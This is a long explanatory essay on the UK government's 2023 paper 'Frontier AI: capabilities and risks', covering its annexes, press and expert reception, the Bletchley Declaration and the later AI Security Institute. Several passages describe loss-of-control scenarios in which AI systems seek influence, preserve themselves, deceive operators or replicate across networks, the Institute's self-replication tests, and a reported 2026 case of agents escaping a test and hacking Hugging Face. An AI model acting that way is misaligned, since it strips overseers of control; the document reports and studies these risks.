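# Reception and legacy of the UK government's 2023 paper "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks"

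## What the paper said and how it was produced

In late October 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper on what the most advanced AI systems could do and what harm might result. *Frontier AI* was meant to inform the AI Safety Summit, which brought governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park the following week. According to a notice on the publication page, the paper does not represent government policy. Most of the interest in it today comes from what followed: the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the scientific report that the summit commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

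The official record dates the paper to 25 October. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), gives Thursday 26 October, the day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was due to speak about AI. According to the release, the summit would concentrate on misuse by non-state actors and loss of human control over AI systems, with some discussion of effects on society such as election disruption and bias. The discussion paper covers these topics more evenly, with about three pages each in the PDF on societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

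### Who wrote it and who reviewed it

The PDF had a slightly different title, and its subtitle is a fair statement of its conclusion: the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) was "a discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". It names no authors. It does name eight outside reviewers:

- Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour
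- Sara Hooker, of the AI company Cohere
- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton
- William Isaac, of Google DeepMind
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group
- Irene Solaiman, of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models
- Alexander Babuta, of the Alan Turing Institute
- John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York

The reviewers disagreed with one another about AI. Bengio and Christiano had both publicly warned of catastrophe, while Narayanan was one of the better-known sceptics of such warnings. The reviewers did not endorse the paper; they "only provided comments for consideration", and the government disclaimed any suggestion that the text represented their views. The footnotes cite several of them, including Hooker on bias and Narayanan on generative AI in social media.

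Two annexes came out with the paper. The Government Office for Science, which serves the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A, on future risks. Annex B, on security risks up to 2025, has no named author. A third, Annex C, followed in April 2025 with scenarios for 2030.

### What counted as frontier AI

The UK government's *Frontier AI* defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition sets no fixed threshold, so a model that qualified in 2023 stops qualifying once better ones overtake it.

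The definition came from the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set five objectives for the meeting. The first was a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and of the need for action. In the same document, the government said that other AI risks should be handled through existing international processes and domestic work such as its white paper on AI regulation.

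The discussion paper's definition of frontier AI excludes powerful systems with a narrow purpose. Its examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the image generator DALL·E 3. The summit's scope was a little wider and included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The drafters did not keep strictly to this definition. They discuss biological design tools under misuse, and their examples of AI that already causes harm in unexpected ways are recommendation algorithms and medical algorithms, most of which fall outside the definition.

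### From capabilities to risks

The paper's argument starts with how developers make frontier models. They train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, curated data to shape its behaviour. Models built this way could write working code, translate, summarise long documents and score highly in school and undergraduate exams. A model could also power an agent when combined with software called a scaffold, which prompts it to plan towards a goal and gives it tools, such as a web browser, to carry out the steps.

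"Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" said that "today's AI agents currently struggle to perform most tasks" because they got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves or failed at crucial steps. A footnote gives some of the evidence, from ARC Evals, a testing group that began inside Christiano's research centre. ARC Evals gave open-ended tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles, and they failed to identify a company's recent hires.

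The models also produced false answers that sounded confident, became less reliable over long tasks and lacked the detailed context that many real jobs need. But the drafters noted that testing before release often misses what a model can do. They added that better prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning can add to its abilities afterwards at a small fraction of the original training cost. This matters for the risks that come later, because anyone with access to a trained model can make such improvements.

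The paper's case for further progress rests on trends in computing power, algorithms and data. Over the previous decade, the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million. Each year, better algorithms had roughly halved the computing needed for a given result, and training datasets had grown by more than 50%. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", which use the amount of computing and data to predict how well a model will guess the next word. Skill at that task correlates with average performance on many others, but nobody could predict which particular abilities would appear, or when.

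The UK government concluded that rapid progress would probably continue for several years, and that keeping up the pace past 2030 would probably need new approaches. In a footnote, it calculated that if the reported $50 million computing cost of GPT-4 tripled every year for seven years, a single training run would cost $150 billion. (The correct figure is about $109 billion, which hardly changes the point.) In some surveys cited in the paper, the median machine learning researcher saw a better than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but the surveys had response rates of 20% or less, and many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years.

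Before it comes to particular harms, the paper sets out six conditions that could make many of them worse:

- Safe design is hard. Developers cannot write complex goals directly into code, so they train models on approximations of what people want, and users often get round the safeguards with simple prompts.
- Evaluation cannot cover every situation, and developers cannot read off from hundreds of billions of parameters why a model behaves as it does.
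- Use is hard to track. Once a developer releases a model openly, it cannot take the model back.
- Safety standards for AI were still at an early stage.
- Developers may have too little incentive to invest in safety. The comparison is with carbon emissions: a company bears only part of the cost of the harm it causes, and competition adds to the pressure to cut corners.
- A few companies may come to dominate the market, which would leave consumers with less choice and less say over their data.

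Societal harms, the first of the three classes of risk, come from ordinary use. A chatbot might recommend a toxic substance as medicine, or realistic fakes might reduce trust in true information. Automation might displace workers, with IT, finance and law the most exposed sectors. Models also pick up bias from their training data, which matters most in recruitment, lending and healthcare. Removing race and gender from the data has generally not fixed this, because models can infer both from names and locations.

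Misuse covers deliberate harm, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The UK government reported that AI was already saving skilled cyberattackers time, for instance in writing viruses that change to avoid detection. But it wrote that "the uplift provided by current models is limited" because they often gave false or unhelpful answers, and it expected them to help attackers more as they improved. It was more tentative about biology. Studies had shown that models could give instructions for obtaining dangerous materials, but none had yet compared these instructions with what a person could find by searching the web, so the added danger was unknown.

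### The loss-of-control argument

Loss of control is the most speculative and most heavily hedged of the three classes of risk. The UK government described two routes to it, which can reinforce each other.

In the first, people give control away. Organisations keep using systems that do unintended harm, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, because these systems are cheaper than human judgement or at least as effective. As AI improves, the economic pressure to hand over more decisions grows. People also trust AI too much. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 43% of users of generative AI believed that its answers were always factually correct. Once much of the economy depends on such systems, taking control back becomes expensive and perhaps dangerous. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and many people might see it coming without being able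 to stop it. The drafters refer readers to Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*.

In the second route, AI systems themselves act to gain influence. This requires both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures.

According to the paper, the disposition could come from a person who gives a system a harmful objective, such as preserving itself. It could also arise by accident, because developers do not know how to guarantee that a system pursues only the goals they intend, and researchers have seen many unintended goals in laboratory settings. Many possible goals are easier to reach with less human interference, so a system that consistently acts to advance its goals might work to reduce human control without any instruction to do so. The paper notes that some researchers doubt whether anyone can assess such scenarios at all, while others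 regard this one as the default outcome of current AI development.

On capability, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* considered manipulation, hacking and the ability to survive and spread across computer networks. It found "early signs" of these capabilities, but not enough to pose a significant risk. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model that had a built-in opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. On autonomous replication, the paper stated that "No current AI systems have this capability", although agents could perform some of the relevant tasks. For the result to be catastrophic, AI systems would also need some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones.

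The UK government ended the argument by writing that this "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It had already acknowledged that many experts think the likelihood is very low, and that some believe the subject distracts from present harms. The word "extinction" appears once in the paper, in a footnote quoting a 2023 public statement by AI researchers and executives, and "existential" appears only in the titles of cited works.

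The paper's modest conclusion is that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". It calls for countries to build a shared understanding of the risks and keep working together, but proposes no regulation.

### The annexes

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* has a section on existential risk. The Government Office for Science drew on more than 50 experts for the annex between April and September 2023, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but added that many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, it said, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The office also cautioned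 that many of those who say human-level general AI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that attention to unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

Annex A also sketches five scenarios for 2030, ranging from disappointing progress to a company launching a system it calls artificial general intelligence. Annex A said a fuller account would follow "shortly". That account, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), is Annex C, which is dated January 2024 but was not published until 28 April 2025. In June 2026 the office replaced the scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), citing how much capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed since 2023.

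The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* differs in that it draws partly on intelligence assessments, leaves out military uses and makes forecasts for specific dates. It also includes a "probability yardstick" that assigns percentages to words such as "unlikely", so readers can check some of the forecasts against a number.

| Subject | Wording in Annex B | Probability on the yardstick |
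|---|---|---|
| Hacking | "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" | 25–35% |
| Open-source models | "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025" | 10–20% |
| Pace of development, to 2025 | "unlikely that the pace of technological development will slow" | 25–35% |
| Terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains, to 2025 | "will almost certainly remain an impediment" to sophisticated physical attacks | 95–100% |

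Other forecasts give no figures. By 2025 generative AI would be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", and criminals would be "less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware" than to use it for fraud, impersonation and similar purposes. By 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content". The deadline is imprecise. Annex B mostly uses "by 2025" or "to 2025", but one passage refers to the next 18 months, which would end in April 2025 if counted from publication.

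## How the press, researchers and critics received it

The most alarming lines in the press coverage came from the two annexes. The sentence about human extinction that made headlines does not appear in the discussion paper itself, which bears on the charge that the paper dwelt on the subject.

### Where the headlines came from

The London business newspaper City AM reported in its article *No10* that the prime minister's office was "unable to rule out" an existential threat from AI. The Government Office for Science wrote the sentence behind this claim in the UK government's Annex A, which carries a notice that it is not a statement of government policy. City AM also presented "highly unlikely" as the office's own judgement, but the office attributed that opinion to "many experts" and gave no probability of its own.

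The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, credited the right office but wrongly said that the paper drew on UK intelligence. The office said the paper was based on expert consultation and desk research; the intelligence assessments were used in Annex B, a separate document. The mistake probably came from the UK government's press release, which announced all the documents as a single report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments".

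City AM also reported warnings of more severe AI cyberattacks on public services, terrorists developing bioweapons and an "unemployment crisis". These come from the 2030 scenarios in Annex A, which the office said were not predictions. It wrote them to test policies, so it deliberately left out new government action and largely benign futures. In the annex, people are only beginning to worry about an unemployment crisis.

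The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* opened with the warnings in Annex B about weapons and cyberattacks by 2025. It mentioned that would-be attackers still faced obstacles, but left out the UK government's calmer forecasts about new kinds of risk and fully automated hacking.

The BBC made a smaller mistake that may have misled readers more. It described frontier AI as "powerful future AI systems" that exceed the best models of the day, but the government's definition also included the best models already in use. The BBC's readers could reasonably have concluded that the government was concerned only with systems that did not yet exist.

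The main paper, "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks", uses the words "existential" and "extinction" only in its notes. But it still describes existential risk when it reports that many experts think loss of control is a real possibility and "could be permanent and catastrophic".

### What researchers said

The Science Media Centre published the fullest set of reactions, a collection of comments for journalists titled *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. It quotes 22 people, about ten of whom mention the documents. The others discuss Rishi Sunak's speech, the coming summit or AI in general.

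Those who assessed the documents as a whole mostly liked them. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called the report "a good summary of the state of AI", but disliked the mixing of messages about existential threat and economic opportunity. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London said the reports synthesised the literature well. Nicole Wheeler, who works on microbiology and computing at the University of Birmingham, said the risks were "not over-hyped". Liakata had herself advised on the Government Office for Science's report, and the government had drawn on a report by Wheeler and colleagues about AI and biological attacks.

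Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had expected a summit about "far-fetched long-term risks" and was relieved to find more attention to known, near-term ones. But he called the neglect of AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". The UK government's main paper does not discuss AI's energy use, and Annex A mentions it only in passing.

Several experts objected to the scope. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds pointed out that "frontier AI" was a term only a few months old, and that it excluded the task-specific systems that were much more common and already on sale. He said most of the same risks applied to those systems. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought the report concentrated too much on language models. Wheeler, despite her approval, believed that specialised biological models were then more dangerous than frontier models. I think the objection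 to scope is the most damaging criticism of the paper's content, because the paper itself uses narrow systems for several of its examples.

Kerry McInerney, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, warned against pushing bias and misinformation aside "as mere 'social harms'". Her warning applies more to the summit's agenda than to the paper, which has a separate section on bias under the heading "Societal harms". The paper also describes discrimination by a model as "a kind of alignment problem", meaning the same sort of failure as an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

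Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, read the paper as making "the bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity". The passage he cited is about systems that might act to reduce human control and does not mention destroying humanity. Armstrong added that his company had made substantial progress on the problem.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath rejected outright the idea that AI posed an existential threat. His team, whose research the government had cited, attributed the surprising abilities of language models to memory, skill with language, and in-context learning (completing a task from a few examples). On this account, the models had no emergent reasoning, meaning reasoning that appears without anyone training for it. He concluded that people could deploy the models without fear of hidden dangerous abilities, and that larger models were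 unlikely to start reasoning.

The claim that AI models rely on memory and a few examples has aged badly as a description of the best systems. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it is hard to see how it could have done so that way. The narrower claim, that size alone would not produce reasoning, has held up better, since developers also changed their training methods and gave models tools and more time to work. The inference from "no emergent reasoning" to "no existential threat" was weak even in 2023, because an ability that developers train deliberately can be just as dangerous as one that emerges.

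Much of the sharper criticism was about Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, where, the IET reported, he promised to address AI's "new dangers and new fears" head on. Mike Cook of King's College London said the speech's talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and human extinction only distracted from what was already happening. Ramchurn, by contrast, thought both the speech and the report showed a shift away from existential risk. Mittelstadt and Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds disputed Sunak's claim that governments must understand AI before they regulate it. Wheeler objected to his using catching benefit fraud as an example of AI for social good, because an algorithm in Michigan had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of such fraud and one in Australia had falsely accused around 400,000.

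Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, told the BBC that the summit put too much weight on future risk. But she said the government's reports were "moderating some of the fervour" and exposed a gap between the political position and the technical one.

On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central subject, people more worried about catastrophe noticed the same restraint. The post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks* called the paper "a pretty good primer" and said that catastrophic risk "does get a mention", often with the caveat that the subject is controversial. The post's writer had only skimmed the documents.

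### The distraction argument

The UK government knew that some critics would call the subject a distraction. *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* twice cites an essay by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

In outline, the argument is that attention is limited and existential risk takes up a growing share of it, so AI's current harms get less of it, and technology companies benefit. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed a version of this argument from press articles and found its claims largely unsupported. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

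The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has said that a focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away" from what matters now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made a similar complaint: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." But even with limited attention, worries about AI do not have to compete with each other. Newspapers can make room for several by dropping some other subject, and one worry about a technology can lead people to others, as the title of the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests.

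The premise is much stronger for a summit, where agenda time is fixed. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge told the Science Media Centre that the concerns of most people were "not on the table" at Bletchley. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but compare this to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. Unlike global warming, existential risk from AI is not well established, so the comparison relies on a claim the critics dispute.

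The discussion paper gives loss of control less space than misuse or societal harms, which counts against the criticism that existential risk takes up a growing share of the discussion. A hand count of the main text, without headings, captions or notes, gives about 1,550 words on misuse, 1,250 on societal harms and 1,200 on loss of control. Part of the text on loss of control covers harm that existing algorithms already do. In Annex A, the section on existential risk takes up about ten of 132 numbered paragraphs. Critics have a better case against the annex's treatment of present risks, which the UK government chose not to discuss there in detail on the grounds that other publications already did.

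On the wider public debate, Swoboda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of search trends and funding, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of existential risk increased. This is suggestive, but it cannot show how much interest in AI ethics there would have been without that talk.

Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. In reply, Swoboda and colleagues point to American policy. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. These examples count against a general rule that present harms lose out to catastrophic ones, but they are weak evidence about Britain, where Sunak had promised not to "rush to regulate"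 AI at all.

Concerns about present harms and existential risk overlap in practice. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of the threat, argues that work on present problems would also help against longer-term ones. The Government Office for Science made much the same point in Annex A. There can still be trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but look ineffective to someone concerned with existential risk.

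Wheeler accepted that governments were "behind the curve" on present harms. Unlike the critics, she saw this as a reason to start early on existential risks, so that governments would not fall behind on those too.

Coldicutt told the BBC that it made sense for technology companies to focus on long-term risk, because they stood to lose more from regulation of their current products. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has noted that some of those raising the alarm also invest heavily in AI. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic paper that makes the distraction argument, describes a conflict of interest when technology leaders steer public debates on ethics.

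Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. They attribute the surge of investment in generative AI, which reached $25.2 billion in 2023, to ChatGPT rather than to talk of extinction. The industry is also divided, and Nick Clegg, then at Meta, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere both criticised the focus on existential risk. Companies may still benefit from discussion of existential risk, but that would not show whether the risk is real.

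### What the experiments found

The best direct test of the argument concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments, with 10,800 people in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening text, about existential risks. Other groups saw headlines about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

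The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their effect on views of immediate harms was small and inconsistent:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them (+0.18 on a 5-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the UK, 1,500 in the US | Impact seemed smaller (−0.42 on a 10-point scale), a borderline result; no clear change in likelihood |
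| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No clear change in capability, likelihood or impact |

Participants in the June experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. The only result that suggests distraction comes from the May experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it, although only the May experiment had British participants.

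The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured opinions after a single set of headlines. A person can be very worried about two things at once, but a minister with one summit to plan has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes roughly the right distinction: the findings count against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

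### The Lords committee's verdict

In a February 2024 report on large language models, a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee named cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term security risks. It did not rule out catastrophe, however, because dangerous capabilities might spread fast and there were no early-warning indicators.

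The committee therefore largely agreed with the Government Office for Science about the risk itself and differed mainly in emphasis. The committee's security list is also closer to Annex B than to the concerns about bias that many proponents of the distraction argument put first.

The article that reports this verdict criticises both sides of the debate. It argues that neither existential risk nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI could do to poorer countries, and that people should ask whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries decide which risk matters most. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before large language models.

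## The Bletchley Declaration and the AI Safety Institute

"Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" came out days before governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute. This timing makes it possible that the paper influenced both, but doesn't prove it. The strongest further evidence would be a citation of the paper in a later text. Shared wording, or the same people having worked on both texts, would be weaker evidence because two documents from one government may draw on the same notes.

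Judging by this evidence, the paper had little visible effect on the Declaration. The Institute's founding document clearly draws on the paper, but the Institute would almost certainly have existed without it.

### What governments signed

The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and to develop their own policies on them, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also promised to support an international research network, and said that developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The Declaration contains no deadlines, penalties or limits on what anyone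 may build.

Its wording overlaps with the paper's, but less than one might expect:

| Subject | Discussion paper | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | General-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | The same phrase, extended to narrow AI that could cause harm |
| Misuse | "bad actors" could use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological or chemical weapons | "potential intentional misuse", with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
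| Loss of control | AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Severity | Many experts fear that loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not |
| Bias and privacy | A section on bias, with privacy mentioned only in passing | "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection" in a list of issues to address |

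The closest match between the paper and the Declaration is the definition of frontier AI, which comes from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), published on 25 September. UK officials were already seeking support for a joint statement that month. On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023) described a draft dated 16 October that already contained the warning of "catastrophic" harm. Officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October, the paper's official publication date.

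The draft declaration was closer to the paper than the final text was. It warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", which is almost word for word what the paper says. Negotiators had removed that phrase by 1 November. They had also removed the word "dangerous" from several passages, changing "the most dangerous capabilities" to "the most significant capabilities" and "potentially dangerous" to "potentially harmful".

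The phrase was in circulation nine days before the paper was published, so the published paper cannot be its source. The Declaration's drafters may have seen an early version of the paper, or the paper may have borrowed from the Declaration. Neither document names its authors, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the same officials wrote both. The Declaration does not cite the paper.

The best evidence that anyone at Bletchley used the paper is a ministerial statement of 9 November, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to the statement, the paper and demonstrations by government researchers informed attendees, who came to see misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. This is plausible, although ministers had an interest in saying that their preparations had worked. It also concerns the discussions at the summit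 rather than the Declaration, which governments announced on the opening day.

Later summits gradually moved away from the paper's subject. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on safety science. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 gave more attention to innovation, inclusion and sustainability, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its statement. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on economic development and wider access to AI.

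### From taskforce to Institute

The Institute grew out of a taskforce that was at work well before the paper appeared. Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023, gave it an initial £100 million and made the technology investor Ian Hogarth its chair. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that DSIT had employed just one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that by 30 October the research team had tripled its capacity since September and had 11 partner organisations.

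According to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to the chair of a Lords committee, Sunak announced the Institute on 26 October. That was at most a day after the paper came out. On 2 November the Taskforce became the Institute, keeping its chair, advisory board and research team.

The Institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), cites the paper for the claim that advanced AI poses "significant risks", then discusses misuse, societal harms and loss of control. It also reuses some of the paper's sentences. For example, a definition near the end repeats word for word that AI systems "can contain and magnify biases ingrained in the data they are trained on".

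The government listed four areas for the Institute's first evaluations, and three of them correspond to the paper's classes of risk:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons, correspond to misuse.
- Societal impacts, including bias, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy, correspond to societal harms.
- Loss of control has the same name in both documents. The Institute was to test whether models could deceive their operators, replicate themselves or adapt to attempts to stop them.
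- System safety and security concerns how easily people can get round a model's safeguards. In the paper this is one of the conditions that make other risks worse.

The main omission is job disruption, which has its own section in the paper but is hard to measure by testing a model.

I think this close match is more likely to exist because the Taskforce's plans shaped the paper than because the paper set the Institute's priorities. In September the Taskforce had already named cybersecurity and biosecurity as reasons to test models, and had begun working with ARC Evals, whose experiments on AI agents the paper cites. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and reviewed the paper. The paper did, however, give the new Institute a convenient public account of why its work was needed.

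### A new name and a new government

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

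The objection had some basis. The list of subjects for the first evaluations in 2023 included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". In the Institute's main public report of December 2025, the chapter on societal impacts covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure, but not bias. The report has a separate chapter on loss of control.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and inherited an institute with a strong reputation and no legal powers. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, wrote that the institute was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year. In September the government brought the institute closer to central government by appointing Jade Leung as both its Vice-Chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet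 Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

But such access depends on the companies' goodwill. According to its founding document, the Institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would not decide whether a company could release one. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter of 4 September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

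The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praised the Institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about safety. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

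According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, ministers were struggling in October to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham has since called for a G20 deal on AI in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported the Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* had made much the same point in 2023, stating that existing training methods "may not scale to highly advanced AI systems".

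### How the paper's claims have held up

The Institute's tests offer the best check on what the paper said about AI's abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 models, the latest released in October 2025. The Institute usually ran each task ten times per model. It reports the best result by any model up to a given date, so the figures reflect the frontier rather than a typical system.

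| Test | Early result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% |

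The paper described the help that models gave cyberattackers as limited but likely to grow, and both judgements look right. In early 2023 the best models could complete cyber tasks that took a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they succeeded half the time at tasks that took an expert over an hour. In 2025 the Institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, one that usually requires more than ten years of experience.

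Long attacks were still difficult for AI models. The Institute built a network of computers that imitated a real target, divided an attack on it into nine stages, and published results for the first three. Models completed the easiest of these increasingly often but rarely completed the other two, even though the Institute tested each stage separately. This supports the forecast in Annex B that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

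Annex B was also right that open models would not overtake the leading commercial ones by then, although they were not far behind. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards.

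The paper left open how much AI adds to an ordinary web search in biology. The Institute has since tested this by asking people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute scores such protocols on a ten-point scale and has checked a selection of AI-written ones in a laboratory.

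That is a real answer to the paper's question, but a protocol is only one step towards a weapon. The Institute also reports, without giving figures, that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and more often when they used it more. Models scored up to 60% above experts on biology questions partly because the questions were very hard, with experts averaging only 38%. In 2025 models still failed to design plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

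"Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" stated that AI agents struggled with most tasks, which was accurate at the time but out of date within two years. Agents improved on hour-long software tasks partly because of better models and partly because of better scaffolds around them. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on a public software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. The paper had predicted gains of this kind.

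"Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" stated in 2023 that no AI system could replicate and sustain itself across computer networks. The Institute tests this ability by breaking it into smaller tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60% on 11 of the 20 tests. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The Institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. The paper's claim therefore still held in 2025, although models had come much closer to being able to replicate themselves.

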